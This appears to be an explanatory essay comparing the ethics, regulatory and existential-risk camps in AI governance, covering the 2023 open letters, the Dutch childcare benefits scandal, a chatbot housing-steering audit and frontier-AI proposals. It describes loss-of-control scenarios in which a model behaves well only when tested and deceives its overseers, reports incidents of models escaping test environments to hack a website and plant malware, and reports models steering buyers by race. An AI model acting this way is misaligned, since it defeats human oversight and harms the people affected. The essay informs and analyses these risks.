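# AI ethics, AI regulation and existential-risk concern: can one governance approach serve all three?

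## What are the three camps, and how did they come to be opposed?

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers and officials had long debated what it should contain, but the debate reached a wide public only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Three camps have done much to shape that debate. The ethics camp works on harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. The regulatory camp treats AI risk as a matter of legal duties, standards, enforcement and redress. The existential-risk camp prioritises the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. All three camps are loose, and many people belong to more than one.

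Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause and may keep causing. An existential risk, in this debate, usually means a risk of human extinction, though Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that ethics researchers also use the word for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it.

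### Who belongs to each camp

The ethics camp consists of academics, former employees of technology firms and civil-rights campaigners. Its best-known figures include Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her in 2020; Margaret Mitchell, who also worked on ethics at Google; and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with early funding from private foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. The AI Now Institute is another base for the camp, and its main academic venue is FAccT, an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

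The older core of the existential-risk camp includes Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, publicly backed the camp in 2023. Its members debate on the web forum LessWrong and work at non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and some work inside the AI companies. Much of the camp's money and staff comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The camp's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.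 Justen estimates in *A guide to the AI tribes* that it has spent more than $530 million on AI risk since 2016. Justen's employer discloses that it receives money from Coefficient Giving.

Lawyers, officials and consumer advocates make up the regulatory camp. They work at agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and at advocacy groups such as the Center for AI and Digital Policy. They meet in hearings, standards committees and courtrooms, and taxpayers fund many of them. Unlike the other two camps, this one is united more by a method than by any particular harm its members fear. A lawyer who drafts audit requirements may worry about biased hiring software, engineered pandemics, or neither. The camp therefore includes people on both sides of the dispute between the other two, which is the dispute most histories of the field describe.

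### Separate beginnings

The two older rival camps developed separately. Justen traces the existential-risk camp to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list that Yudkowsky joined as a teenager around 1995. Bostrom also frequented the list, as did Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky at first wanted machine superintelligence as soon as possible. By 2001 the main concern had become how to design a benevolent system, and Yudkowsky never found a satisfactory solution. The early existential-risk camp nonetheless helped to start the AI industry. At a party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first large investment within weeks.

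Effective altruists came to worry about AI by a different route. The movement's founders, many of them in Oxford philosophy circles, began with evidence-based giving to people in extreme poverty. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sharply criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Four years later Open Philanthropy made advanced AI an official area for grants, and by 2019 leading effective altruists ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century. They reasoned that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Effective altruists and Yudkowsky's circle never fully merged. Some around Open Philanthropy see Anthropic, founded in 2021 by dissatisfied OpenAI staff, as the cautious developer that may prevent catastrophe, while many around Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

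The ethics camp came out of research on algorithmic bias, together with critical theory and the social study of science. Justen dates it to the mid-2010s and says that findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in courts' sentencing tools energized it in 2016. By 2022 its practical results included model cards, short documents that Mitchell and Gebru had helped devise to record what a model is for and how it performs. The Biden White House had also drawn on the camp's work in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

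Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has objected to any talk of a "schism" between the two communities. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted, she called the framing ahistorical because the two had never been united. Bristow and colleagues support this point, reporting that in many cases the communities had hardly dealt with each other. This lack of contact helps explain why they talked past each other once the same reporters began interviewing both.

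### The letters of 2023

The occasion for the dispute was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in late March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace their makers, and risk losing control of civilisation. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm, much of which could have come from the regulatory camp. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Bengio and Elon Musk, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marc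 Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which asked the FTC in the same week to stop new GPT releases.

The first work in the letter's first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell on the risks of ever-larger language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignored actual harms, and listed three that the letter left out: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They asked for regulation that forces companies to disclose training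 data and answer for their products, and for a say for the people whom AI systems hit hardest, such as migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies had taken. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," and reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

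The reply was not very fair on synthetic media, since the letter raises propaganda in its first question and proposes watermarks as part of the answer. The critics were right about working conditions and the taking of data, which the letter does not mention. It has only one sentence on concentrated power, which opposes leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The critics also caught a blunder. The institute had listed eugenics, next to human cloning, among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, which implied that eugenics had not yet harmed anyone.

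The Future of Life Institute responded to its critics on the day of their statement. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff called discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour "deeply concerning", pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act and for FTC action against misleading claims about AI, and described present and future problems as "not mutually exclusive". This addressed the accusation of indifference but did less to address the complaint about priorities, because an organisation can support work on present harms and still use its one great moment of public attention for something else.

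Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence asks the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It was kept short deliberately, and signatories did not have to accept a pause, a date or any theory of how the catastrophe would happen, so people who agreed on little else could sign. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of publication, 30 May, counted more than 350 signatories. They included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI who later wrote about the divide between the camps.

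The signatories also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their presence hurt the statement's reception more than its wording did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that AI was already harming people around the world and that addressing these harms was crucial. But to many in the ethics camp, executives warning that their own product might end the world looked like advertising and a way to distract regulators from its present faults.

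### The quarrel hardens, and a fourth group joins it

The dispute that followed was often personal, and Bristow and colleagues collected grievances from both sides. Ethics researchers accused the existential-risk camp of being a closed circle of well-off, highly educated white men who were comfortable enough to worry about the far future. Some traced the camp's ideas to eugenics and coined the acronym TESCREAL for the movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, in which they saw its roots. People on the other side complained of name-calling in place of argument, objected to critics who dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect", and compared work on bias alone to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues selected these quotations, many of them from blogs and social media, and withheld some references to protect individuals. The quotations show how the loudest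 people spoke, but are weak evidence of how common such views were.

By June 2023 a third camp, the accelerationists, had become prominent. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) described "at least three extremes": people warning of doomsday; Meredith Whittaker, a leading figure in the ethics camp, who criticised corporate power; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could. Accelerationists believe that faster AI progress is the morally right course and that regulation is the main threat to it. The movement began on Twitter in late 2022 as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Its early theorists wrote of following the "will of the universe" towards ever greater intelligence. Andreessen's version, which spread further, drew less on physics and more on markets, and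 counted both existential risk and technology ethics among the enemies of progress.

Accelerationists have since had more influence in Washington than either of the camps they oppose. Justen describes how the movement dissolved into a "Tech Right" with posts in the Trump administration, while the ethics and existential-risk camps held no positions of power there at the end of 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to suit the companies it covers. Ethics researchers had made much the same accusation two years before, but they wanted stricter rules for the companies, whereas Sacks wanted fewer.

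The older quarrel continued after the shift. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) found that everyone favoured "AI safety" but there was no agreement on what the term meant. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the tension between safety and ethics as persistent, and as shaping which risks governments and firms address and which they sideline.

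### What the map leaves out

Bristow and colleagues call the division into two sides a false binary and begin by describing the caricature of each. In one, ethics people care only about social harms, think these have social causes and regard recent progress as hype. In the other, safety people care only about extinction, think the problem is technical and believe the hype. The usual labels make matters worse. "Short term" is wrong for bias and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can make the people who study them sound shortsighted. "Long term" makes those who use it sound farsighted, and it is probably wrong too, since systems that don't behave as their designers intended may do serious harm within a decade. Reserving "ethics" for one side overlooks that longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Reserving "safety" for the other implies that being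 misidentified by a biased police system is not a safety problem.

Their stronger argument is that views on AI don't sort neatly into camps. People disagree about whether machines will soon do most paid work, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether open-weight models are dangerous, and how far anyone can still steer the technology. Answers correlate with the camps, but plenty of people hold combinations of views that fit neither caricature. Security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and much of the world outside the rich countries fit badly or not at all. So do Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who regard AI as transformative in the way that electricity was, and who reject both utopian and apocalyptic accounts. Bristow and colleagues still accept that the two communities differ, above all on how likely AI systems are to escape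 human control.

Other writers divide the field differently. In Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The first two correspond roughly to the existential-risk and ethics camps. The warriors talk about terrorists and an arms race with China, some from real concern for national security and others for money. Schneier openly sides with the reformers, and "doomsayers" is not a neutral term. Justen does not count the China hawks as a separate group, arguing that nearly everyone in Washington invokes beating China, in support of contradictory policies. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reduces the field to two stories, one in which humanity must slow down together and one in which the United States must outrun China, and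 adds that many leading players want to believe both at once.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, treat accelerationists as the third camp instead. They compared one text from each camp: MIRI's statement of the problem, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and DAIR's research philosophy. They looked at what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role science plays and how much room is left for human choice. The three were unexpectedly similar on the last point. Each treats the future as more or less settled (extinction, abundance or entrenched injustice) unless people adopt its remedy. The finding is suggestive, but the choice of texts makes it more likely. Manifestos are written to make one course of action look unavoidable, and MIRI is near the extreme of its camp, so three such texts will show sharper divisions and more fatalism than a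 sample of the people in each camp would.

Schneier, Justen, and Oldenburg and Papyshev all leave the regulatory camp off their lists of factions, and Bristow and colleagues mention regulators only in passing, as one of many groups that a two-sided picture omits. Schneier presents law as the remedy, in the form of tighter rules on corporate power and a publicly run AI project. Lists that sort people by what they fear have no obvious place for people who share a way of working. Gillian Hadfield, who directed an institute for technology and society at the University of Toronto and has spent her career studying how legal rules get made, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

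## What does each camp count as harm, and what does it want done?

People who sign the same letter may want different things from a government because they have different harms in mind. Members of the ethics camp usually begin with people a system has already harmed. Lawyers and officials in the regulatory camp begin with duties that a company or agency has broken or could break. The existential-risk camp begins with a catastrophe that has not happened. These starting points also lead to different explanations of what goes wrong and different standards of evidence.

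### The ethics camp: harm to people and groups

The ethics camp's concerns range from biased decisions about jobs, credit, housing and welfare to the underpaid work of data labellers. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) lists privacy, discrimination and the loss of an effective remedy as the main human-rights problems when governments automate decisions. The people harmed most tend to be poor, foreign-born or from ethnic minorities, and they are the least able to contest a decision. The camp argues that the trouble usually starts outside the software. Developers train systems on the records of an unequal society, institutions use them on people with little power, and secrecy prevents anyone from correcting the mistakes.

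All of this happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch state covers part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, from a third of the cost for high earners to 96 per cent for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and settles the account later, so a family can easily end up owing money back. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, grew steadily harsher about fraud from 2011 and introduced a "risk classification model" in 2013 to screen applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructed how the model worked, using parliamentary papers and an investigation by the Dutch privacy regulator.

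The tax authority developed the model by comparing past applications that had turned out correct with those that had not. The model scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it scored higher. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who received no explanation of the score. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This is a weak defence, since a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality, whatever other passports they hold.

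Once a family was selected, its payments stopped immediately. Officials then demanded more proof of entitlement, often refused to say what was missing, and could label a parent a fraudster for leaving out a signature or paying a contribution late. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If a parent accused of fraud owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. The authority also had a reason to be severe, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

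Janet Ramesar, a parent interviewed in DutchNews.nl's *The childcare benefits scandal* (2021), had worked for years at a government agency. The tax office kept telling her it had not received her proof of full-time work. It stopped her benefit and ordered her to repay €40,000. Her debts kept her out of jobs in financial services, she fell ill, and child services moved her son to his father's home. When Ramesar obtained her file, it described her as a single mother and gave her ethnicity as Indian, although she was born in the Netherlands to parents from Suriname.

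Her account does not establish that the model selected her, and few parents could have found out whether it had selected them, because even the officials handling the cases did not know the reasons for a score. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (Heikkilä, 2022) opens with the best-known victim abroad, Chermaine Leysner, who received a bill for more than €100,000 in 2012, a year before the model existed. Officials also investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, without using the model, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians. A parliamentary commission also blamed MPs and the press for whipping up alarm about fraud, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

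The model therefore flagged people for a punitive policy that was already in place. The case is good evidence for the ethics camp's claim that the harm comes from a system and an institution together. It is poor evidence that algorithms alone ruin lives, because the policy would still have ruined a parent who forgot a signature even if the model had been perfectly accurate.

Amnesty International therefore asked the Dutch government to ban the use of nationality, ethnicity and close substitutes for them in scoring people for suspected crime or fraud. It wanted no opaque systems in high-stakes work such as detecting welfare fraud, and no self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights. It also called for binding human-rights assessments at every stage from design to use, a public register of government algorithms, independent oversight, and compensation for the discrimination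 itself as well as for the money lost. Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports that Amnesty International gave a similar warning that year about Denmark, where the authorities use algorithms to look for welfare fraud.

Some campaigners go to court instead. Blokker describes a case that a coalition of Dutch civic groups brought against SyRI, a system for detecting social-security fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that SyRI breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Blokker wrongly treats SyRI as the system behind the childcare scandal, which involved a separate system, but the judgment is still a rare example of people outside government stopping such a system.

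The camp also wants the people affected to have a say, and the Dutch aftermath suggests why. DutchNews.nl's *Good lawyers, jobs and their good names back* (2021) described parents who wanted more than money. One of them, Woodrow, was in a conservatorship, a legal arrangement that had put someone else in charge of her finances. To leave it, she had to prove to a judge that she was free of debt. She spent hours on the phone to the tax office, which helped only after a television programme announced that she would appear on it.

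Redress has been nearly as troubled as the original policy. The cabinet promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each and at first expected several thousand victims. It has now compensated 44,000 people. At least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC. The government counted parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without a warning letter, and it believed those who said they had received no letter, although officials repeatedly pointed to records of the letters. It seems that the state compensated many parents without examining their cases properly, just as it had punished parents earlier. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the figure of 20,000 but said it could not know without reassessing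 every file. If NRC's sources are right, at most 24,000 of those paid were real victims. That is close to the estimate in Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) that 26,000 people were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds, though the two figures do not count quite the same thing. Other families are still in trouble. DutchNews.nl's *Families in tax office scandal “shocked” by repayment demands* (2026) quoted a parent whom the authorities had given a few weeks to pay all her previously frozen debts.

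Newer systems give the camp similar worries. Estate agents in the United States have a long history of racial steering, which means guiding home-seekers towards or away from neighbourhoods according to their race. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights organisation, looked for steering in chatbots. They asked seven language models to recommend five postal areas to a homebuyer in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. Some prompts gave no further details, some added preferences such as a budget or a safe area for a family, and some also told the model to work out the buyer's priorities before answering. The team repeated each combination 20 times, producing 20,160 sets of recommendations. They then measured whether a model recommended an area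 more often when a larger share of its residents were of the buyer's race.

When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, generally just one of the seven models steered Black buyers towards Black areas in Chicago, Houston and New York, but more did so in Los Angeles. Adding the buyer's preferences to the prompt usually increased the number of models that steered. In Chicago, when the buyer wanted a family home, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black buyers to mostly Black areas on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They directed other buyers with the same preferences mainly to the more prosperous North Side. But in Houston, adding preferences removed or reversed the steering of Black buyers towards Black areas. Telling the models to infer the buyer's priorities often weakened the steering of Black buyers,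 but in New York and Houston it sent Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas.

Companies have since replaced most of the models the team tested. The prompts also stated the buyer's race outright, which few real users do, and the models had no internet access. The study is good evidence that chatbots can steer buyers and that results in one city are a poor guide to results in another, but it is weak evidence of how often buyers meet steering today. The Alliance and eight other civil-rights and consumer groups went further in a September letter to US Senate leaders. They wrote that leading commercial models steer Black homebuyers to areas of lower economic opportunity, and did not mention how much the results varied by model and city (Common Cause and others, 2026).

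### The regulatory camp: duties someone can enforce

A lawyer in the regulatory camp would ask which duty the tax authority broke in the Dutch case, who could enforce it, and why nobody did so sooner. The breach of European data-protection law was fairly plain. The right to the benefit did not depend on a second nationality, so the authority had no good reason to keep that information. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator held that the authority should have deleted the data. Compliance Week reported that the regulator also objected to the "Dutch or not Dutch" indicator in the automatic selection of risky applications. A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 over a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

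The regulation camp can count almost anything as a harm if the law can define it as a wrong and assign responsibility for it. Unlawful discrimination, unsafe products, deceptive claims and misuse of personal data all qualify. The victims may be consumers, workers, citizens or honest competitors. The camp attributes these harms to incentives, arguing that companies and agencies take risks with other people's welfare when no rule forbids it or when they don't expect anyone to enforce the rule. It prefers evidence that a judge or inspector would accept, such as test results, internal documents and complaints.

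US housing law shows how a social harm can lead to a legal duty. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed discrimination in selling and renting homes, including steering. Courts then developed two ways of proving discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification. A chatbot that recommends different areas to Black and white buyers with the same preferences looks like disparate treatment. If the chatbot has no information about a buyer's race but recommends areas using a feature that closely tracks it, that would raise a question of disparate impact.

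Enforcers also needed a way to detect discrimination, because a buyer who visits one agent can't tell what that agent shows to others. They send pairs of testers who differ in race but have similar finances and needs, and compare what each is offered. Samad and colleagues modelled their audit on this method, but they point out that estate agents hold licences and have duties under the Act, whereas no comparable licence exists for a language model that does part of an agent's job. Legal protection may also weaken, because the US housing department proposed in 2026 to withdraw its rule on disparate impact, the branch of the law best suited to software that discriminates without any mention of race.

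Many lawmakers who want to cover AI more generally sort systems into tiers by how much damage they could do. They ban a few uses, attach heavy duties to sensitive ones such as hiring, credit or welfare, and leave most others nearly alone. These rules are use-based, meaning that a system's use triggers the duty, however simple or advanced the software is. The Dutch risk model was simple software by today's standards, but it was used to decide whose income to cut off, so a sensible tier system would rank it high.

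The next step is to check a system before anyone sells or uses it. The provider has to test it, document its data and design, and show that it meets the requirements. For some products, an independent assessor must agree. Such a check could have caught the citizenship question in 2013, before any parent lost money because of it. It also matters who has this duty. The offender in the Dutch case was a government, and Renske Leijten, a Dutch MP who had helped to expose the scandal, complained to Heikkilä that the draft of the EU's AI Act protected people mainly against private companies.

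Statutes tend to set broad requirements, such as that a system be accurate or free of unlawful bias. Standards committees turn these into tests that an engineer can run. A committee writing a standard for housing chatbots would have to decide which cities to test, whether testers should state the buyer's race or only hint at it, and how strong a correlation counts as steering. None of these choices is purely technical. Given the results of Samad and colleagues, a committee that tested for steering of Black buyers only in Houston might pass a model that would fail in Chicago.

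Liability applies when prevention has failed. An injured person can usually claim compensation by proving a breach of duty or a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to guard even against dangers that no regulator foresaw. But the claimant needs evidence, and the Dutch tax authority refused to give parents its reasons. The €30,000 payments came from a political decision after years of pressure from journalists, lawyers and MPs.

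This approach most often fails at enforcement. The privacy regulator did not punish the use of nationality data until eight years after the model went into service. Its two fines totalled €6.45 million, paid by one part of the state to another, while compensation at the minimum rate for 44,000 people comes to more than €1.3 billion. Fines of that size would probably not have deterred anyone. The Venice Commission (2021), a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, found the failings serious and systemic but concluded that the mechanisms of the rule of law did work in the end. They worked too late for families who had already lost their homes.

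Governments can also waive a legal duty. The September letter to the Senate concerned section 10509 of a digital assets bill, which would let federal agencies exempt financial firms' AI test projects from existing law. Common Cause and others warned that a firm could be protected from enforcement even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully refused mortgages to Black applicants with credit as good as white applicants'. They added that the agencies' reports to Congress could not name the firms involved. This is the opponents' reading of the bill, and they chose the worst cases it might permit. Still, the objection is typical of the camp, which sees little value in a right that an agency can waive in private.

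The method works poorly for some kinds of harm. Courts require a claimant who can show a personal loss, and nobody can show how much of a general decline in trust one company's synthetic media caused. Paired testing avoids this problem in housing, but only because testers can compare two sets of offers.

Products also change faster than the rules for them. The housing audit tested versions of the models that were already old when it was published, and an official certificate based on the same tests would have been just as dated. Regulators can require new tests after each important update, but then they have to decide which updates are important and find people to do the testing.

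Compensation fails altogether when the damage cannot be repaired. A court can compensate someone for a lost business but cannot restore the years a parent spent apart from a child, and after a global catastrophe there might be no courts. Regulators have to act before such harms occur, often on evidence that would not win a lawsuit. Aviation and nuclear regulators already work this way, and the existential-risk camp has borrowed a good deal from them.

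### The existential-risk camp: catastrophe and loss of control

The existential-risk camp fears two main routes to catastrophe: people could use a powerful model to do enormous damage, or a model could escape human control. The potential victims are everyone alive and, for those who accept longtermism, everyone who might have lived later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the policy argument. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and lawyers such as Gillian Hadfield. The paper names three features of frontier models that make ordinary regulation difficult. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, because developers cannot fully predict what a larger model will be able to do. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Models can also spread quickly through theft, copying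 or open release, after which nobody can recall them.

In the misuse scenario, a model gains an ability that used to require rare expertise, such as designing a biological weapon or finding serious flaws in critical software. Someone bypasses the model's safeguards, or obtains its parameters and removes the safeguards. A small group can then do what once took a state, and one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anderljung and colleagues cited as an early warning sign an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of useful ones. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The experiment showed only one step of the scenario, because designing a molecule is much easier than making and spreading it.

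The loss-of-control scenario has more steps. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they have no dependable way to check what aims, if any, the training has produced. Companies then give the model longer tasks, computer access and less supervision, because that makes it more useful. A model with the wrong aims could behave well in tests if it could tell it was being tested. It might then deceive its overseers, copy itself to other machines or gain access to money and computing power, and the overseers might notice only when they could no longer stop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the abilities that experts associate with this outcome, including scheming, persuasion, a model's awareness of its own situation, offensive hacking, self-replication and the ability to do AI research.

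The argument depends on every step being possible, and critics can attack any of them. They can argue that training may produce obedient systems, or that overseers may catch the bad ones in time. Anderljung and colleagues themselves said it was unclear whether models would tend to deceive, though they thought it rash to dismiss the possibility. Because the final event has never occurred, the camp relies on evidence that a court would treat warily: theoretical arguments, laboratory tests of dangerous abilities, forecasts and expert opinion. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) relies heavily on statements by prominent researchers and company heads, which show that informed people are worried but not that they are right to be.

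Some of the intermediate steps have since happened. Common Cause and others, including civil-rights groups, described two incidents in a letter to the Senate, even though the letter was about mortgages and housing. They said that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not notice until a week later, after Hugging Face had gone to the police. In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model left its confined environment and installed malware in open-source software. Both models crossed boundaries that people had set for them, but neither went on to resist correction, so the incidents support the early part of the story more than its end.

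The camp's remedies range from fairly conventional regulation to a near-complete halt. Anderljung and colleagues were at the moderate end. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials would know what companies were building, and a way to make companies comply. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities and controllability, have outside experts check them, use the results to decide whether to release them, and keep monitoring them after release. For enforcement, Anderljung and colleagues considered letting a supervisory authority punish violations, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly to develop one. They offered these as options and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too vague for a statute. They also wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and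 that frontier rules should add to those efforts.

Miotti and Wasil, who worked for the campaign group Control AI, wanted much more. Writing before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, they objected to the voluntary policies under which companies promise to test their models as they grow and add safeguards when the tests show danger. They argued that under these policies the company decides how much risk is acceptable, nobody can punish it for breaking its promises, and development continues until somebody proves that a model is dangerous. They wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to provide positive evidence of safety before starting, as the builder of a nuclear plant does.

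They combined this with a global cap on training, set as a compute threshold. This is a legal trigger based on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a model-based rule because it depends on a property of the model, not on how people use it. Miotti and Wasil proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT, everywhere except at a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Regulators would have to approve runs in a middle tier and would leave small ones alone. Governments would also prepare a "kill switch", a rehearsed procedure for detecting an emergency, alerting officials, and halting training or withdrawing a model from use.

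Advocates favour compute thresholds because training a large model takes many specialised chips, which come from few suppliers and are hard to hide. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. But in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for international control ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so the cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 would have banned every model above that threshold outside the international laboratory.

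A fixed compute cap also becomes less strict over time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability, the cap will allow models with abilities it used to exclude. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work the review discusses, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, far more often than treaties usually change. They see compute as a first filter to help officials decide which models to examine more closely through evaluations.

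Those evaluations also have limits. Small changes in wording can alter a model's results, and nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, another researcher whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, notes that a high score may not prove danger either, since a model that answers biology questions well may still do little to help an amateur trying to build a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that policymakers could not easily dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could do the work with a model's help.

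Poor safety tests affect the dispute about the burden of proof. If regulators must prove that a system is dangerous, almost everything gets through. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove safety instead, which with poor tests almost no developer above the threshold could do, so a licensing system would become a moratorium until the science improves. Miotti and Wasil would probably accept that result, but many of the people who wrote about licensing in 2023 would not.

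The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 lies between the two. Two members of the team work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. The treaty would allow AI development above a compute threshold but put all of it under strict oversight. Auditors would examine each company's models, its protection against theft, and how it makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The team intended parts of the scheme to start immediately and the rest to adapt as research improved. They left out labour markets, the environment and global inequality, saying that these issues mattered but that the proposals they had reviewed did not directly apply to them.

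The table sets the three positions side by side. Individual members of each camp often hold only part of what it lists.

| | Ethics camp | Regulatory camp | Existential-risk camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harms | Discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse, concentrated power | Breaches of legal duties, such as unlawful bias or unsafe products | Human extinction or comparable catastrophe |
| Who suffers | Mostly poor people, migrants and minorities | Consumers, workers, citizens, honest competitors | Everyone, perhaps including future generations |
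| What goes wrong | Institutions use systems built on unequal records against people with little power | Firms and agencies take risks because duties are missing or nobody enforces them | Developers build models that they cannot control or keep from misuse |
| Preferred evidence | Documented cases, audits, testimony | Test results, records and complaints that would stand up in court | Capability tests, incidents, theory, expert forecasts |
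| Remedies | Bans on some uses, a say for affected people, public registers, redress | Risk tiers, checks before sale, standards, liability, fines | Evaluations, licensing, compute caps, treaties |

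## Why do the camps rank the same risks differently?

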